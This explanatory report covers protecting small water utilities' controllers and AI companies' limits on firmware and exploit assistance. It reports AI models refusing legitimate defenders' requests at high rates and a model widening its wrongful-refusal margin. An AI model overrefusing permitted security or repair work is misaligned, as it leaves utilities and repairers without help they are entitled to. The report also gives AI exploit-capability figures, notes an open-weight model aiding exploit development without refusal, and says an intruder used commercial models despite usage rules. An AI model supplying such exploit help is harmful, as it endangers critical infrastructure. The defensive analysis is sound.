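Many controllers have a physical switch with program and run positions. The run position blocks changes to the control program over the network. The FBI, CISA, the NSA and four other agencies tell owners to check the program before turning the switch to run, since this also locks in anything an intruder has already added. The switch costs nothing to use, but someone has to drive to the station for each change to the program. On many controllers, an attacker can still change values in the run position, such as the water level at which a pump starts, because operators need to adjust these while the plant is running.

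The switch can protect a controller with compromised firmware only if it works in hardware. If the firmware reads the switch's position and decides what to allow, an attacker whose code has taken over the firmware can ignore the switch. Triton, malware discovered in 2017 in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, gave attackers this ability. They needed the controllers' key switches in the program position to install the malware, but afterwards it followed their commands in any position. For the WAGO controller, the switch would therefore be a better defense against misuse of the engineering protocol than against the exploit.

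Turning off the file-transfer service works better because it stops this exploit completely, though it leaves the flaws in the basic network code. The agencies also recommend disabling remote terminals, remote desktops and web pages when a plant doesn't need them. The main difficulty is finding out which services the plant needs, because a maintenance program might use file transfer to save backups.

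### Noticing an attack and recovering from it

The same few computers in a small pumping station exchange the same kinds of messages all day, so a new program arriving at 3 a.m. should be easy to notice. The agencies recommend watching for writes outside scheduled maintenance, commands that change a controller's operating mode or program, and connections from computers that engineers don't use. Repeated crashes may also be a sign of an unreliable exploit.

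An attacker who understands the firmware can avoid crashing the PLC and make it report false readings, but still has to send messages that a separate monitor can record. An independent gauge on the tank also helps, because the operator can compare it with the level on the screen. Monitoring works poorly against an intruder who uses the contractor's computer during normal hours. It is also the hardest measure for a small town to keep up, because someone has to look at the alerts and be able to act on them.

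AI might eventually do some of this work. McLaughlin reports that Vanderbilt University and the organizers of a volunteer project for rural utilities are training AI agents to defend water systems in real time, with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA. Forescout suggests that owners decide in advance which actions they would let such a system take and how staff could reverse them. An agent that wrongly cut off the operator during a flood could do as much harm as an intruder.

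The best evidence from real attacks is for backups and manual operation. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump, according to McLaughlin. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, citing CBS News, reports that they isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The two accounts may describe different parts of the work. Nobody lost service, because the town's water tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, credit the tower in their headline.

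In Plymouth, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and switched to manual operation. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) reports that South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept water and wastewater moving through manual operation. The FBI and EPA found that the damage to each victim depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation and partly on what the controller did. These towns may therefore also have been lucky in which controllers were compromised.

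Operators can still run a pump manually when the PLC's firmware is compromised if the switch on the pump panel bypasses the PLC. On some panels, the switch is only an input to the PLC, and compromised firmware can override it. The operator should check whether the switch works with the PLC turned off during a drill. A town with only one operator can't run its pumps by hand for weeks.

The backup should include the control program, the network settings and any passwords. The agencies recommend storing it offline and checking it for malicious changes before restoring it. Since a backup can't repair a ruined controller, the town also needs a spare unit, preferably one already loaded with the correct program.

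The agencies don't give prices for these measures. The hours below are invented to illustrate how the cost might be distributed in the first year.

| Measure | Assumed hours | Does it work if the attacker fully understands the firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the internet | 4 | yes |
| Separate networks | 16 | yes, unless the firewall fails |
| Gateway for remote access | 12 | yes, unless the attacker takes over a user's session |
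| Run switch | 1 | only if it works in hardware |
| Unused services turned off | 2 | yes, for flaws in those services |
| Monitoring, one hour a week | 50 | partly |
| Backups and a manual drill | 16 | yes, if the manual controls bypass the PLC |

At $150 an hour, these 101 hours would cost about $15,000, or $9 per resident, not counting equipment. Half of that is for monitoring. A town that could afford only a few days of work would do best to start with the internet connection, the unused services, the backup and the drill, which together take 22 hours.

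### Safety devices without software

In 2026, Iranian-affiliated attackers could disable alarms and automatic shutdowns because the protective logic ran on the same PLC as the rest of the control program. A safety device with its own wiring would have kept working.

In the pumping station, this could be a float switch near the top of the tank, wired into the pumps' power circuit. When the water lifts the float, the circuit opens and the pumps stop, even if the PLC is signaling them to run. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, and an overload relay cuts the power to a motor that draws too much current. In a treatment plant, a small chemical tank limits how much an attacker can add to the water before somebody refills the tank. Simple versions of these devices have no firmware or network connection, so a remote attacker can't change how they behave.

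Chris Hughes, a water operator in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR that talking to security experts had raised the possibility of a hacker bursting a pipe by making the water pressure fluctuate. A relief valve limits the peak pressure in such an attack, but protecting against a very sudden surge may require other equipment, such as a surge tank or valves that cannot close quickly.

Safety controllers are an alternative for more complicated processes, but they are computers with their own firmware. Attackers used Triton against safety controllers, and the Siemens models targeted in August 2026 include some safety controllers. If one controller handles both normal operation and safety, a single exploit could disable both. In Forescout's movable bridge scenario, a mechanical limit switch in the motor's power circuit could still stop the bridge at the end of its travel.

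Hard-wired devices mostly protect people and equipment, not the service. A pump's safe state is usually off, so an attacker can cut the water supply by stopping the pump, and the town then depends on stored water and manual operation. The devices also wear out and need regular testing. A float switch that has hung untouched in a tank for ten years may be stuck. There are no published statistics on attacks that such devices stopped. The case for them comes from process safety engineering, where designers have long assumed that the main controller will sometimes fail, and a controller under an attacker's command is an extreme case of failure.

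### Manufacturer patches and network filters

A patch from the manufacturer is the most complete repair for a coding error because it removes the flaw, which makes an attacker's knowledge of it useless. The seven agencies advise owners to install patches during planned downtime, but to consider acting sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

AI makes it more dangerous to wait for planned downtime to install a patch. An attacker can compare the old and new firmware to see what the manufacturer changed, which helps locate the flaw. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested how well AI agents recover flaws from compiled code and turn them into working exploits. On 100 tasks, an agent using the open-weight model Kimi K3 recovered the flaw 64 times but never produced a working exploit. The test also included Codex with GPT-5.6 and Claude Code with Opus 5, and at least one of the three agents exploited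 the flaw in 22 tasks. The rates for controller firmware may differ. Still, an owner who waits a year for the next outage should assume that attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch long before then.

If there is no patch, or the outage is months away, the owner can put a filter in front of the controller. For the WAGO flaw, the filter could discard any login message longer than a genuine one, which is the check missing from the firmware. The filter needs no change to the PLC, so it can't ruin the PLC, and the owner can remove the filter in minutes.

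A filter that enforces such a rule is much better than one that only recognizes a particular exploit, because an attacker who understands the flaw can rewrite the exploit to look different. Even a good rule covers only known flaws. A filter that allows only the few kinds of message the pumps need also blocks attacks that use some unknown flaws, but someone has to update the list of allowed messages whenever the plant changes, and a mistake could block a legitimate command. The filter must also be able to read the traffic, which is easy with the unencrypted protocols of old controllers and harder with newer protocols.

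### Patching compiled code

An owner without the source code can sometimes correct the firmware with a micropatch, which changes only the few instructions that contain the flaw. When DARPA started its Assured Micropatching program in 2019, the hard part was proving that the rest of the system would still work after a patch. DARPA (2019) wanted to cut the time for testing and installing a patch from "months and years to just days".

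Some of the program's tools help an engineer find the faulty part of the compiled code, others propose a change, and others check what the change does. Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* describes one tool, VIBES, that takes a correction written as source code, compiles it and inserts it into the existing program. VIBES then produces a mathematical proof that it made only the intended change. The proof doesn't show that the intended change was the right one. For a PLC, an engineer would also have to check the timing, since a few extra instructions in the wrong place could trip the watchdog.

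DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that the program achieved its aim, produced patches for known flaws in embedded systems, and cut testing and installation from months to days. Siemens supplied one of the tools. But the two-page summary gives no success rates and names no industrial controller that was repaired. ARPA-H's *AMdP* describes a follow-on project at the US health research agency that aims to automate the same kind of repair for medical devices.

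*Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) reports more detailed results for ordinary connected devices. It covers the common case in which a device contains an old version of an open-source library whose developers have already fixed the flaw in a newer version. The paper's tool compiles the fixed version, matches it against the old code in the device, and transplants only the parts that differ. This took 14 minutes on average. The tool uses conventional program analysis, not AI agents.

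| Test | Successful patches | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| 14 known flaws, each compiled in three ways | 32 of 42 (76%) | the flaw was gone and the library still worked |
| Six known flaws in firmware from 30 devices | 126 of 131 (96%) | the tool applied the patch and the library still worked |

The 76% is the better guide to whether a patch removes a flaw, because the researchers had no input that would trigger the flaws in the real firmware and so could not confirm directly that those patches worked. Four of the six flaws, all easy cases in two libraries, also accounted for 117 of the 126 successful patches, while the tool patched only three of seven copies of a library for recording network traffic. The researchers ran the tests on a desktop computer that imitated the devices' processors, not on the devices.

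The method would not help the town with its WAGO controller. The method needs Linux firmware and the source code for a fixed version of the affected code, but the controller runs an old version of Nucleus, whose source code is not public. The method might suit newer PLCs that run Linux. An owner or a security company could have AI agents list the open-source components in the firmware, as FirmHive does, and then patch the outdated ones.

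*ICSPatch* (2022) patches flaws in the control program while the PLC keeps running, because many plants can stop only for scheduled maintenance. It connects remotely with administrator rights and changes the faulty instructions in memory. It can't repair firmware flaws, and the remote administrator access it needs would also be valuable to an intruder.

No one has published tests of AI agents writing micropatches for PLC firmware. The nearest example is Brown's repair of a PC's BIOS, where Claude's first correction disabled the computer. The research on proofs therefore complements AI well. At a pumping station, an agent could propose a patch with little effort, and a separate tool could check that it changes nothing else. Somebody would still have to test the patched firmware on a spare controller and take responsibility for installing it. A manufacturer might refuse to support the modified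 unit, and a plant with a certified safety system might need a new certification.

### Signed firmware

Signing still works after an attacker has read all of a device's firmware, because the manufacturer keeps the private key and the attacker can't sign an altered version without it.

But a signature proves only who issued the firmware, and the issuer's own code may have flaws. If the town's WAGO controller had signed firmware, the exploit would still work, because it runs in memory while the genuine firmware is operating. Signing would mainly make it harder for the attacker to replace the firmware and stay in the device after a restart. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the device has to refuse older versions. The owner then can't go back to the previous version when an update causes trouble, which is usually the easiest remedy.

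Adding firmware signature checks to an old device is difficult because the checking has to start in code that an attacker can't replace. Many newer processors contain a small permanent program that verifies the firmware before running it, but older ones usually run whatever is in their memory. A manufacturer can release an update that checks the signatures of all later updates, which blocks altered firmware sent through the normal update process. But an intruder who exploits a memory flaw or opens the case may be able to write to the memory directly and remove the check. The update also has to reach devices whose owners seldom install updates, and a mistake in startup code can leave a device unable to start.

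The manufacturer then has to protect the private key for as long as the devices are in use. If the key leaks, attackers can sign firmware that every device will accept. If the company loses the key or goes out of business, nobody can issue another patch.

Firmware signing can prevent owners from patching their equipment even when the manufacturer is doing well. Jänich and colleagues note that signature checks on products such as the Amazon Echo block custom firmware, which would include their patches. They argue that cheap devices with poor security are often easy to repair for the same reason they are easy to attack. If WAGO had signed the firmware of its older controllers and then stopped updating them, a utility could not install even a perfect micropatch.

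Humphries' proposal of an owner's key could solve this for industrial equipment too. The controller would accept firmware signed by the manufacturer or by its owner, and the owner could register a key only by turning a switch inside the cabinet. A remote attacker can't turn the switch, provided it works in hardware. Small utilities might not look after their keys well, so a contractor or an association might have to hold them. Manufacturers would have to design this into new controllers, because it depends on the permanent startup code that the old ones lack.

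### Who pays for small water utilities

The agencies hold manufacturers ultimately responsible for building secure products. They ask manufacturers to ship controllers that don't expose their management functions to the internet, and not to charge extra for basic security features. This is only a request, and it comes too late for controllers already in service. Owners have to protect those themselves, often through a contractor who set up the network and may not know about the attacks.

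About 90% of US water utilities serve fewer than 3,300 people, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) by FDD, a Washington research institute, but many rules and grants are aimed at larger utilities. A 2018 law requires risk assessments only from utilities that serve more than 3,300 people. Industry groups want a new organization to write minimum standards, but these would mainly cover utilities of at least that size. WaterISAC's *EPA Report* (2025) mentions more than $9 million in federal grants for midsize and large systems.

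Rob Lee, who heads Dragos, told NPR that political leaders would have to ask people to pay more for security, perhaps 15 cents on a water bill. If that were a monthly charge on 700 households, the town would raise $1,260 a year, about a twelfth of the $15,000 in the example above. Larger towns could cover their costs this way, but small ones would need outside money or a shared specialist.

The US Department of Agriculture has tried sharing specialists among rural water utilities. It already sends the utilities traveling advisers, called circuit riders, and it added cybersecurity to their work in a one-year pilot that ended in 2025. The advisers completed 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts. Utilities were most willing to take part when advisers came in person and used plain language. FDD reports that both the House and Senate versions of the farm bill include dedicated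 cybersecurity teams of this kind. The pilot did not measure whether utilities had fewer intrusions afterwards.

Volunteers and private companies are also helping. Nearly 450 experts worked with utilities in seven states over two years, but Jake Braun, who leads the volunteer project, told NPR that charity could not pay for it forever. In August 2026, the National Rural Water Association and its partners opened a center through which security companies will send warnings to small utilities. Corman (2026) told a congressional committee about another project, UnDisruptable27, which looks for affordable ways to protect the water supply of utilities' most important customers before a possible conflict in 2027. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) asked Congress for more federal support after the July attacks.

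On August 31, 2026, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a pilot program in Texas that offers free cybersecurity and AI tools to water systems that lack resources, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency created in 2025, oversee it. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* lists a dozen participating companies, including Microsoft, Dragos and Forescout. The companies test utilities' defenses, fix weaknesses and provide AI tools for the staff.

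Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* puts the number of public water systems in the state at more than 7,400, plus more than 3,000 wastewater plants, but doesn't give the number that will take part. At the circuit riders' rate of 24 full assessments a year, covering the water systems alone would take about 300 years, so the companies will need much faster methods to reach most of them.

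According to most accounts, the pilot lasts six months, which would take it to the end of February 2027, but Cybersecurity Dive reports 60 days. As of early December, neither the White House nor Texas appears to have published results. The useful results would be how many exposed controllers the pilot took offline and how many utilities could operate manually afterwards. It is also unclear who will pay for the tools after the free period, and the companies providing them have an interest in selling subscriptions.

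National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross rejects the idea that the government should just "write a check" to utilities, and wants to find a solution in Texas before expanding it to other states and sectors. The previous administration tried to require cybersecurity audits of water systems, but the EPA withdrew its rule after several states challenged it in court. Congress is now considering the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would direct the EPA to write security standards and require utilities to fix serious weaknesses. Water industry groups prefer to lead standards work themselves.

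### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, puts more of the burden on manufacturers. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including PLCs, and its requirements take effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are using, and serious security incidents |
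| December 11, 2027 | new products must meet the security requirements, and manufacturers must handle flaws throughout a support period |

The support period must be at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. It must also reflect how long they are likely to use it, and the act's introductory text notes that industrial control systems often stay in use for significantly longer than five years. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates free of charge and keep each one available for at least ten years. They must also tell buyers at the time of purchase the month and year support ends.

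Much will depend on how long manufacturers decide a controller is likely to last. If a manufacturer sells a PLC in 2028 with the minimum five years of support and the plant uses it for 20 years, the owner will have no guarantee of new patches for the last 15. Regulators could object that five years is too short for such a product, but the act doesn't set a longer minimum for industrial equipment. The buyer will at least know when support ends and can compare that date with a competitor's.

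The act does much less for products already sold. Its security requirements apply to a product placed on the market before December 11, 2027, only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date, and a patch that only fixes a security flaw normally doesn't count. So the act doesn't require WAGO to write an update for the controllers it sold years ago. The date applies to each unit, not to the model, so a manufacturer can't keep selling newly made units of an old design without meeting the requirements. Spare parts that replace identical components are exempt, so plants should still be able to get some old modules.

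The reporting duty does cover older products. If WAGO learned that attackers were exploiting one of its old controllers, it would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and inform affected users, even if it had no patch. Without a patch, the owner would have to rely on the compensating controls, but might hear about the attacks in time to check those controls.

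## Limits on AI access and on publishing flaws

AI companies decide who gets help with analyzing firmware, and people who find flaws decide how much to publish. Both can make attacks on old controllers harder by limiting access or withholding details, but these limits also affect people who want to protect or repair the same equipment.

### Why a request is hard to judge

A contractor who has lost the password to a town's pump controller might ask an AI agent to find the part of the firmware that checks passwords. The manufacturer's security team might make the same request to look for mistakes, and an intruder might make it to get past the login. All three would upload the same file, and the correct answer would be the same for each.

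The manufacturer and the intruder both start by asking the agent to analyze the firmware. Their requests differ only later, when the manufacturer asks for a fix and the intruder asks for an exploit. By then the agent has finished the analysis, which used to take much of an expert's time. An AI company that blocks only the exploit still leaves the intruder with a good analysis, while one that blocks the analysis also turns away legitimate contractors. The company can check a user's identity, but that doesn't prove the user owns a particular controller.

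### Rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans disrupting critical infrastructure, including water treatment plants, and looking for flaws in a system without its owner's permission. It exempts research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, provided the work is legal. An American owner who breaks the lock on a PLC to repair it may not qualify, because copyright law has no specific exemption for doing so. When Claude operates machinery capable of high-risk physical actions, the policy requires that a qualified person be able to stop the machinery and that limits on pressure, speed and the like not depend on the model.

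Anthropic also uses classifiers, AI systems that check requests and block some of them. Its published list of what they should block for Claude Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, includes sabotage of physical processes, exploit development, and security assessments of PLCs and other industrial controls. Anthropic accepts that security professionals routinely develop exploits and assess controllers. In its view, they differ from attackers in who they are and who authorized the work, so it planned to block such requests until it could better restrict access to people it trusts. It classes reverse engineering of malware as harmless, but none of its categories mentions reverse engineering ordinary firmware to repair a device.

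OpenAI's rules also depend on permission and intent, but the company has been less consistent about reverse engineering. In May 2026, it said its general model would refuse approved defenders less often on certain tasks, including reverse engineering compiled programs. In June, it recommended a specialized model for reverse engineering, penetration testing and exploit development. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, bans malware and interference with infrastructure but does not mention reverse engineering or industrial controls.

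### Programs for vetted defenders

All three companies relax some restrictions for users they have vetted. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| Program | Who can apply | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | organizations and individuals | analyzing malware, checking suspected flaws, responding to attacks |
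| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organizations, up to 75 users | authorized break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organizations, up to 25 users | authorized break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | organizations and individuals | finding flaws, analyzing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organizations and individuals | authorized research on flaws, testing exploits |
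| Google, Fairwind | organizations | finding and fixing flaws, reverse engineering for defense or academic research |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. An individual needs a government identity document, and an organization needs its registration details and secure logins. Red Team Access takes two weeks or more and requires evidence of professional testing, such as certificates or past reports. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organization might not get access, including the legal environment it works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

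A small water utility should qualify for Defense Access, since Anthropic names operators of critical infrastructure among the intended users. It is less clear whether Defense Access would let the utility test its own PLC for flaws, because Anthropic lists break-in tests of critical infrastructure under Specialized Access. A contractor who maintains the controls for several towns would need separate approval to work on customers' systems.

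Google is more selective. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reports that Google has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, core technology platforms and operators of critical infrastructure. Flynn lists healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance as infrastructure sectors, but not water. Applicants must go through their Google Cloud account team, which a town with one operator is unlikely to have.

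In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises small operators $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, with water utilities and grid operators among the priorities. After the July attacks on water utilities, the company had already offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in free credits.

None of the three companies names independent repairers among the intended users. A mechanic could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI as an individual, but would have to present the repair as security work.

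### Legitimate work that the models refuse

None of the companies appears to publish how often it refuses legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. Users of Claude Opus 4.7 complained that it blocked harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Anthropic accepts some wrongful refusals as a safety margin, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic admitted the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

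OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that safety checks on the company's Astra model may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security and long-running agent tasks. Reverse engineering can easily involve long runs. For example, the final stage of Forescout's WAGO port took eight and a half hours.

OpenAI has published how often its models complete requests for advanced work, such as getting past logins and combining flaws into an exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI wants its ordinary model to refuse most such requests, so these are not error rates. Approval for Blue evidently makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work, so a researcher who needs to prove that a PLC flaw is exploitable would probably need Red.

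### A downloadable model with less hacking skill

These access rules work only if the company runs the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model can't check who is using a downloaded copy or see their requests. Built-in refusals may not help much either. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without refusing.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the decision amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to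 81%, compared with 33% for K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has offered the weights for download since early November.

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so most of the gain came from other training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, which for the new model used much more reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at writing and debugging code probably gets better at writing exploits too. If so, a developer can't remove most of the hacking skill without also making the model a worse programmer.

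The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This matters more to an attacker who has only one controller to experiment on and might ruin it than to one who can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two tries would succeed 96% of the time, although the model probably tends to fail on the same hard tasks.

Unlike access rules, removing training data still limits a model after download, at least until somebody trains it further. But a utility's security team gets the same weakened model as an intruder. Moonshot also can't recall K3, and other developers of open-weight models don't have to follow its example.

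### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw, with or without AI, first reports it privately to the manufacturer, sometimes through an intermediary such as CERT@VDE or CISA. The manufacturer confirms the flaw and prepares a patch, and both sides publish on an agreed date. A deadline discourages the manufacturer from delaying indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally allows 90 days for a patch and, if one arrives in time, another 30 days for users to install it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days.

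Industrial manufacturers often need longer than Project Zero's limit allows. In Forescout's OT:ICEFALL project, they took an average of 178 days to publish an advisory, about twice that limit.

Anthropic makes the usual argument for disclosure, that publishing a flaw helps the people who can repair it more than it helps those who want to exploit it. This is convincing for a web browser that updates itself. But the owner of an older WAGO controller has no update to install, so publication gives attackers information that stays useful for as long as the controller is in service. Extending the disclosure deadline would not help if the manufacturer never intends to write a patch.

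In such cases, the finder can publish only what owners need to set up compensating controls: which models have the flaw, how serious it is and which service to turn off. Owners don't need a working exploit. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the disclosure deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, but leaves out the technical details. A similar notice for unsupported controllers would give owners time to isolate them before anyone publishes more.

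AI makes it less useful to withhold details about a flaw. Claude reproduced the Danfoss login flaws with few published details, but it needed much more help with the WAGO memory flaw. Withholding details therefore seems to hinder attackers more for memory flaws in unusual firmware than for simple login flaws, though stronger models may reduce the difference.

### More flaws than manufacturers can check

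Manufacturers can also meet disclosure deadlines only if they receive a manageable number of reports. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system, each of which could give a user more privileges than intended. OpenAI was still working with partners to disclose and fix them. If checking each flaw took two hours, the invented figure used earlier for firmware, one person would need 20 weeks just to check them, which is longer than 90 days.

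A manufacturer that searched 100 old firmware images with FirmHive would face a similar problem, with about 3,700 suspected flaws. Checking them all within 90 days would take about 14 people working full time.

Worthless reports also take up time. At the end of January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had complained about a flood of poor reports written with AI.

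Public vulnerability databases are also under strain, though AI agents did not start the problem. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and lists of affected products to published flaws, fell far behind in early 2024. Without a list of affected products, a controller's owner can easily miss a flaw in a component like Nucleus.

The OpenAI and curl examples concern ordinary software. If PLC manufacturers receive similar numbers of reports, they will have to decide which to handle first, and those about products they no longer sell will probably come last. Even before AI agents, few of the affected manufacturers in Forescout's Memoria project published patches.

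### What secrecy and openness cost

Keeping a flaw secret harms operators most when an attacker already knows about it, because the operators get no warning to disconnect a modem or turn off a service. Publishing it does the most harm to those who can't act on the warning. A large plant with security staff may be able to isolate the affected controllers within days of an advisory. A small town may never read the advisory, and then the main effect of publication is that more attackers know how to get in.

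Repairers usually benefit from published analyses, which save them the one-off cost of understanding the device (F in the cost formula). But they can lose out when the manufacturer responds with a patch. For example, the flaw Schlarp found in the Elgato lamp's signature check also lets the owner install different firmware, an option the owner would lose if Elgato fixed it.

A published analysis of a flaw saves attackers the one-off work of doing their own, and a published working exploit saves them even more. If the flaw is kept secret, they have to do that work themselves. Well-funded groups can afford to, and AI is making it cheaper for the rest. Publication can also hurt an attacker who has been using a flaw in secret, because some owners will then block attacks that use it.

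### How much time the limits buy, and for whom

Limits on AI access would not have stopped the July attacks on water utilities, because the attackers apparently needed no exploit. The Monterrey intruder used commercial models despite the AI companies' rules. The limits matter most for attackers who need a model's help to understand firmware or write an exploit.

The companies treat some of the benefit as temporary. OpenAI describes a narrowing "defender's window" and wants defenders to use its $1 billion within six months. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so its restriction is also likely to cover fewer flaws as those models improve.

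If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, that delay may give a software company enough time to find and patch many flaws in a product that updates itself. The delay is much less useful to a PLC owner waiting for a patch, because the advisory alone could take that long. But the owner of the pumping station could take the controller off the internet and turn off unused services in about six hours, by the earlier estimate. So even a short delay leaves time for some of the most useful protections, if somebody tells the town about the danger and pays for the work.

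The delay does little to help repairs, and some people working on them will have legitimate requests refused in the meantime. The limits probably do most to slow attackers with little skill or money. A state-backed group can hire the specialists who did this work before AI agents, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.
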